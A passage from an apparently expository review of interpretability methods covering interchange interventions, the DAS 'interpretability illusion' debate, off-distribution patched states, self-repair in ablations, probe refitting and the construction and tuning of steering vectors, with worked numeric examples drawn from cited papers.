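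Their example is a circuit for hierarchical equality that computes the final answer directly from all four objects and separately records whether the first two match, though this record doesn't affect the answer. A change of variables can make the circuit look as if it compares each pair and then compares the results. But setting "the first two match" to false then requires replacing the rule that computes the final answer, which isn't what people usually mean by changing a stored value. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that a good explanation should predict what the system does on new inputs and after more training. For example, if a child who can compare shapes and faces really compares each pair first, the child should also be able to compare shapes and arrows. An algorithm can support such predictions only if its variables correspond to something the system uses on new cases.

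This answer keeps "implements" as a precise term and explains why the memorizing network in the addition example seems like a cheat: we could not use its map to learn what the network does with a triple it had not memorized. But it also makes "the network implements this algorithm" a much weaker statement than most papers intend. It leaves open which maps to allow, and suggests that the right choice may differ between tasks and between brains and artificial networks.

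One of its arguments is too optimistic. Geiger, Harding and Icard write that Sutter and colleagues found the required maps strikingly hard to identify, and that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. That is true of one algorithm, which copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step; its IIA stayed around 50 percent. The maps were quite learnable for the algorithms that compare pairs and for the indirect-object task.

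### Several explanations can pass the same tests

Even if everyone agreed on a class of maps, more than one algorithm could pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They took two different algorithms for XOR and tried assigning the intermediate steps to every possible set of neurons, without any learned change of coordinates. They found 159 assignments with a perfect IIA, including at least one for each algorithm.

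They also worked in the other direction, first looking for parts of the network that compute XOR by themselves and then asking what each neuron in them could stand for. They found 85 such circuits, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment.

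These counts probably overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues treat the same algorithm in two different places as two incompatible explanations, but a network may hold the same value in several places, as happens whenever the residual stream carries a result from one layer to the next. XOR is also unusually easy to explain in many ways. Apart from a little added noise, it has only four distinct inputs, so there are just 16 ordered pairs for ruling out wrong explanations. When they trained a network on several logic functions at once, the number of explanations fell as they added functions, up to about four. However, they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, so the problem is not limited to logic gates. Nobody can run the exhaustive search on a language model, and Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone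 who expects the problem to vanish at that scale should explain why.

None of the replies to Sutter and colleagues fully removes this difficulty, because two algorithms can both use simple maps and both work on new inputs. Méloux and colleagues suggest that this may not matter if the goal is prediction or control, since each of the 159 assignments correctly predicts the effects of its swaps. But someone who wants to know which steps the network takes has to find interventions for which the remaining algorithms predict different results, such as changing two variables at once or using a source like (2, 4, 6) in the addition example. If they find none, they can conclude at most that the network behaves as each remaining algorithm predicts.

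## Checking for unnatural states and compensating components

Patching the right activation can still lead to a wrong conclusion, for two reasons that the patching score doesn't reveal. The edit may put the model in an off-distribution state, where components that normally have no effect begin to change the output and make a false explanation look correct. Later components may also compensate for most of the edit's effect, which makes an important component look unimportant.

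### A patch that works by the wrong route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a network small enough to check by hand. With its coordinates reordered, it takes a number x and computes three hidden values, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, x, 0). The output is h₁ + 2h₃, so the network returns x. h₂ also equals x but has no effect on the output. Changing h₃ would strongly affect the output, but h₃ is zero for every input.

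With x = −1 as the base and x = 1 as the source, patching h₁ alone turns the base state (−1, −1, 0) into (1, −1, 0), and the output becomes 1, as it should. Patching along the direction (0, 1, 1)/√2, which doesn't involve h₁, also gives 1. The base has a component of −1/√2 along this direction and the source has 1/√2, so the patch adds (0, 1, 1) to the base. The new state is (−1, 0, 1), and the output is −1 + 2 = 1. The patch succeeds for every other pair of inputs too, so its interchange intervention accuracy is perfect, although the network never uses this direction.

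Patching h₂ or h₃ alone would not change the output. Patching h₂ gives (−1, 1, 0) and leaves the output at −1, while patching h₃ replaces a zero with a zero. When the direction combines them, the difference in h₂ sets how far the patch moves the state, and the resulting change in h₃ changes the output. Makelov and colleagues call h₂ causally disconnected and h₃ dormant, and they call the misleading success an interpretability illusion.

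A transformer's MLPs have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP computes 3,072 internal activations and then maps them to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions cannot affect its output. Many of these dimensions still vary with the information in the residual stream, and DAS can combine one of them with a dormant direction.

Makelov and colleagues looked for this in the indirect-object task, where the name movers depend on a signal about which of the two names came first. They used DAS to find one direction for this signal in the layer 8 MLP, which earlier circuit analysis had found unimportant, and another in the residual stream after that layer. They patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the names, so a successful patch would make GPT-2 small assign a higher probability to the wrong name. The test prompts used names and sentence templates not in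 the training set.

| Patch at the last token | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP, all activations | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, same direction without the part that the name movers' queries cannot use | 127.5% | 63.1% |
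| Residual stream, whole state | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A reduction of 100 percent would mean the model favored neither name. In the MLP, most of the effect disappears when the part of the direction that cannot affect the output is removed, and patching all the activations makes the model slightly more confident in the right name, which would be odd if the MLP carried the signal. In the residual stream, the three patches have roughly the same effect. Makelov and colleagues think the residual stream is less prone to the illusion because everything computed earlier at a position has to pass through it, while information can easily bypass an MLP. They also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and still found a direction, with an even stronger effect. This is hard to explain if the search had found something the model learned.

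The same pattern appeared for facts in GPT-2 XL. A patch along one direction in an MLP could change the model's answer for the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome, but removing the disconnected part eliminated the effect. Makelov and colleagues also showed that a ROME edit to the weights is approximately equivalent to an intervention on one direction, which also fails almost completely without its disconnected part. This may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers where tracing had found little effect, since the edit could have activated a dormant pathway there.

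### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that sound explanations can also meet this definition of an illusion. They apply the test to h₁, the coordinate that carries the input in the small network. The output weights are (1, 0, 2), so the direction (1, 0, 0) splits into a connected part, (0.2, 0, 0.4), and a disconnected part, (0.8, 0, −0.4). By their calculation, patching with the connected part alone moves the output only from −1 to −0.6, which is 20 percent of the full effect, so the test would reject h₁ as well.

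But this result depends on leaving the connected part at its reduced length of about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1 before patching. The patch then adds (0.4, 0, 0.8), the output rises to 1, and h₁ passes. (Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but in this example it makes it smaller.) The misleading direction (0, 1, 1)/√2 also passes after rescaling, because the network has only one output number and both directions therefore end up with the same connected part. So the example can't show whether the test works.

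The example's general point is still correct. Natural states vary along many directions that don't affect the output, so a sound direction may well have a large disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in the small network are arbitrary, since rotating its coordinates turns the misleading direction into the faithful one. They argue that the distinction is real in a transformer because such a rotation would have to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream.

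Wu and colleagues also argue that the cases in GPT-2 come from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2 percent of answers in a model that gets 91.6 percent right, which they consider a failure to find anything. They add that a logit difference can halve with no real consequence, for example when the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. That is a fair warning about the measure, but here the average logit difference was about 3.5, and the patch moved it by roughly 1.6. Makelov and colleagues reply that, despite the low flip rate, three such components together would change the answer.

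Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the experiments on facts. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. The search only had to find some direction that produces the source's answer, and Wu and colleagues suspect that many such directions exist. They would require training on many facts and testing on others.

The two groups agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Wu and colleagues repeated the indirect-object experiment and got almost the same accuracies, about 70 percent in the residual stream and 4 percent in the MLP. They also concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about the order of the names. An experimenter who measured only logit differences could have concluded that the MLP does carry this information. Reporting the share of flipped answers or patching the whole MLP would have prevented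 this mistake.

### How common off-distribution states are

Even the sound patch in the small network produced a state that never occurs naturally, (1, −1, 0), because h₁ and h₂ are always equal on real inputs. This did no harm because h₂ has no effect. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues prove that patching some coordinates of a state but not others nearly always creates such states for some pairs of inputs. Suppose the natural states fill a disk of radius 5 around the origin. Both (5, 0) and (0, 5) are natural, but patching the second coordinate of (0, 5) into (5, 0) gives (5, 5), which is outside the disk, about 7.1 from the center. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes avoids this, because its coordinates can vary independently.

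The proof shows that some pair of natural states will produce an unnatural one, but not that a typical pair will. It also doesn't cover replacing a whole residual state. Such a replacement inserts a vector that the model did produce, although its combination with the states at other positions may be new.

Grant and colleagues then tested three methods on models from the Llama family: adding the difference between two average states, replacing states with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and a version of DAS. They measured how far the edited states were from natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance that the points in one set have to move to form the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two samples of natural states. They stress that this does not make the methods' conclusions wrong.

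Another of their examples shows that whether the distance matters depends on where the state ends up. Suppose that "yes" prompts produce the states (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), while "no" prompts produce (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Three units process the state, each setting negative values to zero, and the network answers "yes" if any of them is active. The third unit computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄, which is zero or less on all four natural states.

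The average "yes" state minus the average "no" state is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this vector to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the answer flips to "yes". But the first two units stay at zero, and the flip comes entirely from the third unit, which no natural state activates. When the same vector is added to the other "no" state, it works through the first unit, as a natural "yes" prompt does. The same intervention can therefore work through the model's own mechanism on one prompt and through a spurious mechanism on another.

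The damage may also appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues add a layer that gives a third answer when a separate context signal is strong enough. A signal of 0.8 is normally too weak to trigger this answer, but it does so once the third unit is active. Tests on prompts without the signal would not reveal this.

An off-distribution state is a problem for some claims but not others. It matters which unit is responsible for the effect if the claim is that the network represents "yes" along the added vector, but not if the claim is only that adding the vector makes the network answer "yes".

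To keep patched states closer to natural ones, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the training of DAS. For each swap, they average natural states that have the variable values the swap should produce, and they penalize the patched state's distance from that average. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering the interchange intervention accuracy. On an artificial task with ten classes, training with the penalty alone gave a distance of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS, and both were over 99 percent accurate. The directions learned with the penalty also worked better on classes outside the training set. However, an average of natural states may not be a natural state. Grant and colleagues also caution that a smaller distance only lowers the risk of activating hidden pathways.

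### Components that compensate

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the backup heads in the indirect-object circuit can hide the effect of ablating other heads. In GPT-2 small, ablating the three name movers changed the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57. Ablating the eight backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

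McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behavior in whole layers while studying factual recall. When they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. They also found that late MLPs tend to lower the score of the most likely token. The compensation surprised them because the models were trained without dropout, a technique that disables random units during training and so encourages redundancy. If a component adds 2 logits to the right answer, but later layers make up for 70 percent of that when it is ablated, the ablation lowers the readout by only 0.6 logits.

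Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, attribute part of self-repair to normalization. Removing a component often reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the next normalization scales up everything that remains. Another part comes from neurons that partly cancel an earlier head's output. If the head writes x and the neurons respond with −0.7x, the net contribution is 0.3x. Removing the head also removes the neurons' response, so the output loses only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda conclude that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

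These neurons differ from backup heads in an important way, since they do nothing new after the ablation. Suppose that the head adds 2 logits in both of the cases below. The counterweight always contributes −0.7 times whatever the head does, while the backup contributes nothing until the head is gone and then adds 1.4. (The numbers are invented.)

| Experiment | With a counterweight | With a backup |
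|---|---|---|
| Ablate the head | Falls by 0.6 | Falls by 0.6 |
| Ablate the other component | Rises by 1.4 | No change |
| Ablate both | Falls by 0.6 | Falls by 2 |
| Ablate the head and hold the other component at its clean output | Falls by 2 | Falls by 2 |

Ablating the head alone can't distinguish the two cases. When there is a counterweight, the head's direct effect is 2 logits, and its total effect, which includes the model's normal response, is 0.6. Both numbers are correct, so it is misleading to say that the first experiment underestimates the head.

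Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of what looks like repair is a counterweight doing its usual work. They asked four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed only in the asserted fact. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53 to 57 percent of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in these core neurons by a dose λ, which is 1 at the neuron's normal value, −1 at its value on the paired statement, and 0 halfway between. If a later component switches on only when the signal is lost, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. If it is a counterweight, its contribution should follow a straight line:

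contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that does not depend on the core neurons, and γ is a fixed slope. A component with a negative slope opposes the core neurons' signal (a counterweight), and one with a positive slope passes it on (a relay). Of the 81 later directions that the core neurons could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model.

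The formula also shows that a standard ablation applies an uncontrolled dose. Suppose a neuron is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. The halfway value is 2, so setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −2, which reverses the signal and doubles its strength instead of removing it. If the two values were 3 and −1, zero would be a dose of −0.5. Zeroing the neuron on many prompts therefore averages over quite different interventions.

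This evidence for counterweights comes from one task with a single-token answer. Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold elsewhere. Five doses in the normal range are also too few to rule out every slight curve. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. The other three did not follow it, so they may be real backups.

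*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) measured the contributions separately. When ten heads that retrieve the right name in GPT-2 XL were ablated, the rest of the network restored 0.97 logits. Heads that normally suppress the answer contributed 0.32 of this by suppressing it less, all other heads and MLPs together contributed 0.51, and normalization contributed the rest. The 0.51 may also include counterweights, so the split does not directly test Ahmad and colleagues' claim.

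Their main result is that compensation weakens as models get larger. They ablated retrieval heads in six Pythia models, which share their training data, and compared the models at an equal direct loss of 0.5 logits. In the 410-million-parameter model, the rest of the network more than made up for the loss, and the readout ended about 0.05 above its clean value. In the 12-billion-parameter model, 0.38 logits of the loss reached the output. The small model's suppressing heads normally subtract about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the large one, so the small model has much more suppression to release.

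At a somewhat larger loss, they also held the responding heads at their clean outputs. These are the results in logits, with a negative number meaning that the readout rose:

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Drop in readout, all heads free to respond | −0.07 | 0.58 |
| Drop with selected backup heads held | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Drop with backup and suppressing heads held | 0.73 | 1.02 |

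The large model still has backups that matter, since holding them fixed increased the damage by 0.30 logits. They are also harder to find, because the set that covered 90 percent of the positive response contained one head in the 1-billion-parameter model and 34 in the largest. These results cover one retrieval task with templated prompts, so it would be unwise to assume that ablations in large models are generally safe from compensation. They do show that a correction factor measured in a small model does not transfer to a large one.

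### Check the distance from natural states

The first check is to compare edited states with states from ordinary runs at the same layer and position. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, automates this. It fits a Gaussian to each component's natural activations and flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for the spread in each direction, is above 2. But typical distances grow with the number of dimensions. They are about 64 for a Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions, so a threshold of 2 would flag nearly every natural state. A better threshold would be based on natural states left out of the fit, for example the distance that 99 percent of them stay below.

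The library then labels a flagged activation harmless if the patch has less than 10 percent of the original effect, and harmful otherwise. This rule cannot identify a wrong mechanism, because a distant patch that works through the right mechanism also has a large effect.

Distance from natural states is a poor guide to which successes are spurious. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models of up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every benchmark prompt and turned on only when an intervention pushed a later layer beyond its usual range. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to identify exactly which successful interventions depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", distance to the nearest natural state scored only 0.21 to 0.46 as a detector of spurious successes, where 0.5 is chance and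 1 is perfect. Spurious successes therefore tended to be closer to natural states than sound ones.

Their alternative checks what happens after the edit by restricting each later MLP neuron to its range in natural runs with the same output, then measuring how much of the model's preference disappears. The score was 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathways pushed individual neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Adding a comparison with nearby natural activations helped in only some cases, so a clean result on this test does not rule out a hidden pathway.

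Liu and Chen also provide some evidence on the dispute between Makelov and Wu. On the pronoun task, when pathways that their test can detect were present during training, 81 to 100 percent of DAS's successes depended mainly on them. Penalizing unnatural activity in later layers cut this to under 5 percent in GPT-2. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, however, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. The figure was about 30 percent for unmodified Qwen2.5-7B on a grammar task, but only when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the genuine direction. An optimized search will therefore exploit a strong dormant pathway if there is one, but ordinary models may not contain many that this test can detect.

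### Vary the dose

Running an edit at several strengths can reveal a route that you would miss by running it only at full strength. Suppose we add only a fraction t of the vector in Grant and colleagues' yes-or-no network. For the state (0, 0, 1, 1), the vector works through the natural unit and the score is 0.25t, so it rises from the start. For (0, 0, 1, 0), the spurious unit computes 1.5t − 1, so the score doesn't change until t reaches two-thirds, then climbs steeply.

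Natural mechanisms can have thresholds too, so a threshold justifies a closer look but doesn't prove that the route is spurious. A useful check is whether the later units that become active at the threshold are ever active on ordinary prompts. For an ablation, the doses should lie between the component's values on the two prompts. Ahmad and colleagues found that responses leveled off beyond that range, so a line fitted at extreme doses is weak evidence of how the component normally operates.

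### Ablate components jointly

Testing every pair of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would take 10,296 ablations, and testing all larger groups is infeasible. Gong and colleagues instead start from a set of heads already known to matter. They measure the effect of ablating each remaining head twice, once with the known set intact and once with it removed, and rank the heads by how much larger the effect is when the set is removed. With three name movers as the known set, this takes 282 ablations plus two shared reference runs.

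On the 0.5-to-1 scale, this ranking scored 0.94 at identifying the eight known backup heads, while the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. To test whether general damage explained the result, Gong and colleagues repeated the procedure with other groups of three heads whose removal disturbed the output about as much, and the score fell to 0.40. They also held the top-ranked heads at their clean outputs after removing the name movers. The model's preference for the right name dropped sharply, so these heads did compensate for the removal. The method depends on the starting set, so it will not find the backups of a component that nobody has identified.

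### Refit the probe after an ablation

Researchers often train a probe, remove its direction from the state and treat the change in the model's accuracy as a test of whether the model needs the information. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this removes much less information than it seems to. Suppose a state stores a binary value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe uses the first copy. Removing that direction leaves (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new one can recover y perfectly from the second copy. The model's accuracy collapses if it uses the first copy and stays the same if it uses the second, but the information is still in the state in both cases.

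Jiang tested this in small sequence models trained to track the parity of a string of bits, the order of a series of permutations, or the depth of nested brackets. After the ablation, a new probe matched the original accuracy in nearly every case. For example, probe accuracy went from 0.987 to 0.988 for parity in one model and stayed at 1.000 for brackets in another. So even if ablating a direction barely lowers the model's accuracy, the model may still need the information. A large drop does still show that the model is sensitive to that direction.

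In a stronger test, the experimenter repeatedly fits a linear probe and removes its direction until no linear probe beats chance on what remains. Removing all these directions from the running model then tests whether it needs the information in linear form. On parity and permutations, removing one direction had reduced the models' accuracy by at most 4.9 percent. Removing the whole set reduced their accuracy above chance by 78 to 98 percent in nine of ten combinations of task and model, while removing random sets of the same size reduced it by less than 4 percent.

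The exception, one training run of a model on parity, gave a convincing negative result. After 23 removals, a new probe's accuracy fell to 51.4 percent, where chance is 50, and the model's accuracy did not change. In that run, the model evidently did not need the linearly readable information at that layer.

The random control is essential because removing many directions does damage whatever they encode. For brackets, Jiang had to stop after removing 100 of the 128 dimensions, with new probes still above chance, and removing random sets of that size already lowered the models' performance by 31 to 64 percent. The control matches the number of directions but not how much the states vary along them or what other information they contain, so part of the damage from the targeted removal may come from losing information other than what the probes detect. In two pretrained models with 130 and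 160 million parameters, the full removal lowered performance on parity by 89 and 71 percent, but most runs reached the limit of 256 directions before the probes fell to chance. These results don't rule out information in a nonlinear form, which a linear probe would miss both before and after the ablation.

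## How to build and apply a steering vector

Steering adds a fixed vector to a model's state, usually to change what the model writes. The experiments so far instead replaced or removed part of the state to find out how the model works. Steering involves more settings than patching, and a poor choice of layer or strength can make a good vector look useless.

### The difference of means

Most experimenters build the vector in the same way:

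1. Collect texts that show the behavior and texts that don't, as alike as possible in every other respect.
2. Run the model on each text and save the residual state at a chosen layer and token position.
3. Subtract the average state without the behavior from the average state with it. The result is v.
4. Generate text on new prompts, adding αv to the residual stream at the chosen layer and positions.
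5. Choose the layer and the strength α on validation prompts, and report results on different ones.

If the states average (4, 2) with the behavior and (1, 1) without it, the steering vector v is the difference, (3, 1). Adding αv with α = 2 moves every state by (6, 2). A negative α steers away from the behavior.

Besides the behavior, v captures any other consistent difference between the paired examples. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al., 2023, often cited as Rimsky et al.) used pairs of identical multiple-choice questions. One copy ended with the letter of the answer showing the behavior, the other with the letter of the opposite answer, and the paper took the states at those letters. Each pair therefore differs in the letter as well as the behavior. If the behavior's letter is A in half the pairs, the letters cancel out in the average.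 If it is A in 70 percent, v includes 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times the difference between A and B, and steering partly just pushes the model toward answering "A". Shuffling the answers prevents this.

It also matters where in the text the states come from. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, compared six options in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with targets such as mentioning dogs, using many emoji or refusing requests. The prompts asked for the target behavior and the answers showed it. A steered text counted as a success if it showed the target and was still readable. These are the average success rates in percent:

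| Source text | State at the last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 48 | 33 |
| Prompt and answer | 25 | 43 |
| Answer only | 22 | 20 |

Answers full of emoji were therefore a poor source for an emoji vector, and the best states came from just before the model started to answer. In a follow-up, Ye and colleagues used texts that stopped right before the target word. For dogs, one text began with an instruction to mention dogs and several example answers, and ended with "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". The last states of these texts gave the best results in all three models. Each rate in the table is the highest over a grid of layers and strengths, so an experimenter who fixes these settings in advance should expect lower rates.

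### Layer, positions and strength

The direct way to choose a layer is to try them all. Panickssery and colleagues found the largest effects around layer 13 of 32 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version. Such a sweep takes a lot of compute if every setting requires generating and scoring text. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) needed 110 steered runs per behavior to cover 22 layers at five strengths.

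They show that the states used to build the vector can narrow the search. At each layer, they project these states onto the line through the two groups' averages and scale it so that the averages fall at −1 and 1. They then divide the distance between the averages, 2, by the typical standard deviation within each group to get an index, d′. A standard deviation of 0.65 gives a d′ of about 3.1. A high d′ means that the groups barely overlap along v.

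On multiple-choice questions, steering at the layer with the highest d′ achieved a median of 83 percent of the best layer's improvement. Trying the three layers with the highest d′ achieved 97 percent and took 15 runs instead of 110. For open-ended text, trying three layers achieved a median of 90 to 100 percent, depending on where the states came from. The layer with the highest d′ can still be a poor choice for a particular behavior. For hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the score from 0.36 to only 0.48, while the best layer reached 0.80.

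Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every position after the user's prompt, and Ye and colleagues likewise steer only during generation. An experimenter can instead steer the whole prompt or only a few of its tokens. The effect on later text then depends on how the software handles stored keys and values, so papers need to report this handling as well as the steered positions.

Values of α from different papers are not comparable unless the vectors have the same length. Suppose the residual state has length 80 and the steering vector v, a raw difference of means, has length 12. Setting α = 2 adds a vector of length 24, or 30 percent of the state's length. If v is first scaled to length 1, the same edit requires α = 24. Reporting the strength as a share of the typical residual length avoids this confusion.

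Panickssery and colleagues limited their multipliers because larger ones made the text worse, so the validation score should include text quality. Some vectors also fail to steer the model as intended. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, adding the hallucination vector raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.54 to 0.78, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.42. The sycophancy vector lowered the probability whether it was added (from 0.63 to 0.60) or subtracted (from 0.63 to 0.56).

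### Other ways to get a vector

The earliest steering vectors for language models came from gradient descent. In 2022, Subramani and colleagues froze a model's weights and searched for a vector that made it write a particular sentence, repeating the search for each new sentence. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues replaced this search by subtracting the model's states on one prompt, such as "Hate", from its states on another, such as "Love". They scaled the difference and added it to the model's states as it processed a third prompt. The steered model continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". A vector for weddings, added at layer 6 of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, raised the share of texts with wedding-related words from about 2 percent to over 90 percent. But a vector from a single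 pair also includes everything else that differs between the two prompts, so later work averages over many pairs.

Also in 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced inference-time intervention. As *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes it, the method trains a probe on each attention head to separate true answers from false ones, and selects the heads with the most accurate probes. It then shifts each selected head's output along the difference of means. The method uses the probes only to select heads, though many people remember it as steering along probe directions.

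A sparse autoencoder (SAE) provides thousands of ready-made directions, one per feature, so the experimenter only has to find the right one. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared this approach with the other methods on 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero.

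| Method | Direction | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | None; an instruction asks for the concept | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | None; training changes the weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Gradient descent, trained to detect and steer at once | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | Average with the concept minus average without | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | The feature's learned direction | 0.165 |
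| Linear probe | The probe's weights | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | Gradient descent on example answers | 0.026 |

The probe and the difference of means detected concepts equally well, but the probe scored far lower at steering. ReFT-r1 also uses gradient descent, so the supervised vector's low score in the last row doesn't show that gradient descent works badly in general. The score may be low because training fits the vector at one length, while the test rescaled it to many others.

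The SAE result depends heavily on how the experimenter picks the feature. Wu and colleagues relied on automatically written labels, which they concede are often shallow. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labeled features with a supervised method and came close to LoRA on the same benchmark. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) describes other recent methods that combine several features. These methods run the SAE on two contrasting sets of texts and keep the features whose activity differs most. One selection score in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) divides the difference between a feature's average activities on the two sets by the sum of its variances. A feature that averages 3 and 1, with a variance of 1 on each set, scores 2/2 = 1. A noisier feature that averages 6 and 2,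 with a variance of 10 on each, scores 4/20 = 0.2.

In late 2026, the difference of means is still the default. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026) calls it the most common way to build a steering vector for language models, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* uses it for its own vectors. The method needs no training and requires few choices, all easy to report.

### The direct effect on the output

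Suppose that no later layer responded to the added vector. Because layers only add to the residual stream, αv would reach the final state unchanged. Let h be the final state without steering, wA and wB the unembedding vectors of tokens A and B, and s the scale by which the final normalization divides the state. (The unembedding vectors can absorb any fixed weights in the normalization.) The logit difference without steering is (wA − wB)·h / s. Replacing h with h + αv and subtracting gives the shift:

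α(wA − wB)·v / s

With α = 8, a dot product of 0.5 and s = 4, the shift is 8 × 0.5 / 4 = 1 logit. This multiplies the ratio of token A's probability to token B's by about 2.7.

The formula treats s as fixed, which is accurate only for small edits. Suppose s is 4 and αv adds 4 to the logit difference before division by s. The formula then predicts that an original difference of 3 becomes 3 + 4/4 = 4. But if αv is perpendicular to the final state and three-quarters as long, s rises to 5, and the new difference is (3 × 4 + 4) / 5 = 3.2. The larger s shrinks the original difference as well as the added one.

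In practice, steering also changes the outputs of later layers. Attention heads can copy the change to other positions, and MLPs can convert it into different vectors. In the example, an MLP that detects v might add another 1.5 logits in favor of A, and a component that opposes the change might subtract 0.6, for a total shift of 1.9. For small α, the total effect is α times the dot product of v with the gradient of the logit difference at the steered layer. This gradient includes every path through later layers and varies with the prompt.

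The direct effect of v favors the same tokens in every context, so without the later layers' responses, a wedding vector would raise the logit of "bride" as much in the middle of a verb phrase as after "the". Later layers can turn the vector into changes that fit the sentence. They can also make the total effect stronger or weaker than the direct effect suggests, which makes it hard to predict from v alone whether steering will work.

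### Predicting where steering works

The logit lens applies the final normalization and the unembedding to a state from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) uses it to choose concepts and layers before any steering, by measuring the share of prompts for which the logit lens already ranks the right next token first. Billa computed this share for 24 concepts with two possible answers each, then steered with a difference of means and recorded how much the target token's probability rose. Across concepts, the highest share at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect, depending on which of five models was used.

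The direct-effect formula helps explain this. If the logit lens can decode the answer at some layer, the states for different answers already differ along directions that the unembedding uses, so the difference between their means has a large direct effect. In three models, the vector's direct effect on the target token correlated with the change in probability (0.73 to 0.84).

The main correlations are partly due to concepts for which both the measure and steering success are near zero. Among concepts scoring above 0.1 on the measure, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B, but stayed at 0.84 or higher in three other models. Across concepts that differed in format and number of answers, the correlation was only 0.18. The measure predicted moderate success for odd and even numbers, but steering had almost no effect because the vector's direct effect ranked the token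 "odd" 13,440th.

The measure selected the best layer or came very close for four of five groups of prompts in Gemma-2-2B. For geography, it selected layer 25, where steering had 0.1 percent of the effect it had at layer 22. In a demonstration on the same model, steering at layer 22 of 26 made the model place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France", while steering at the middle layer had no effect.

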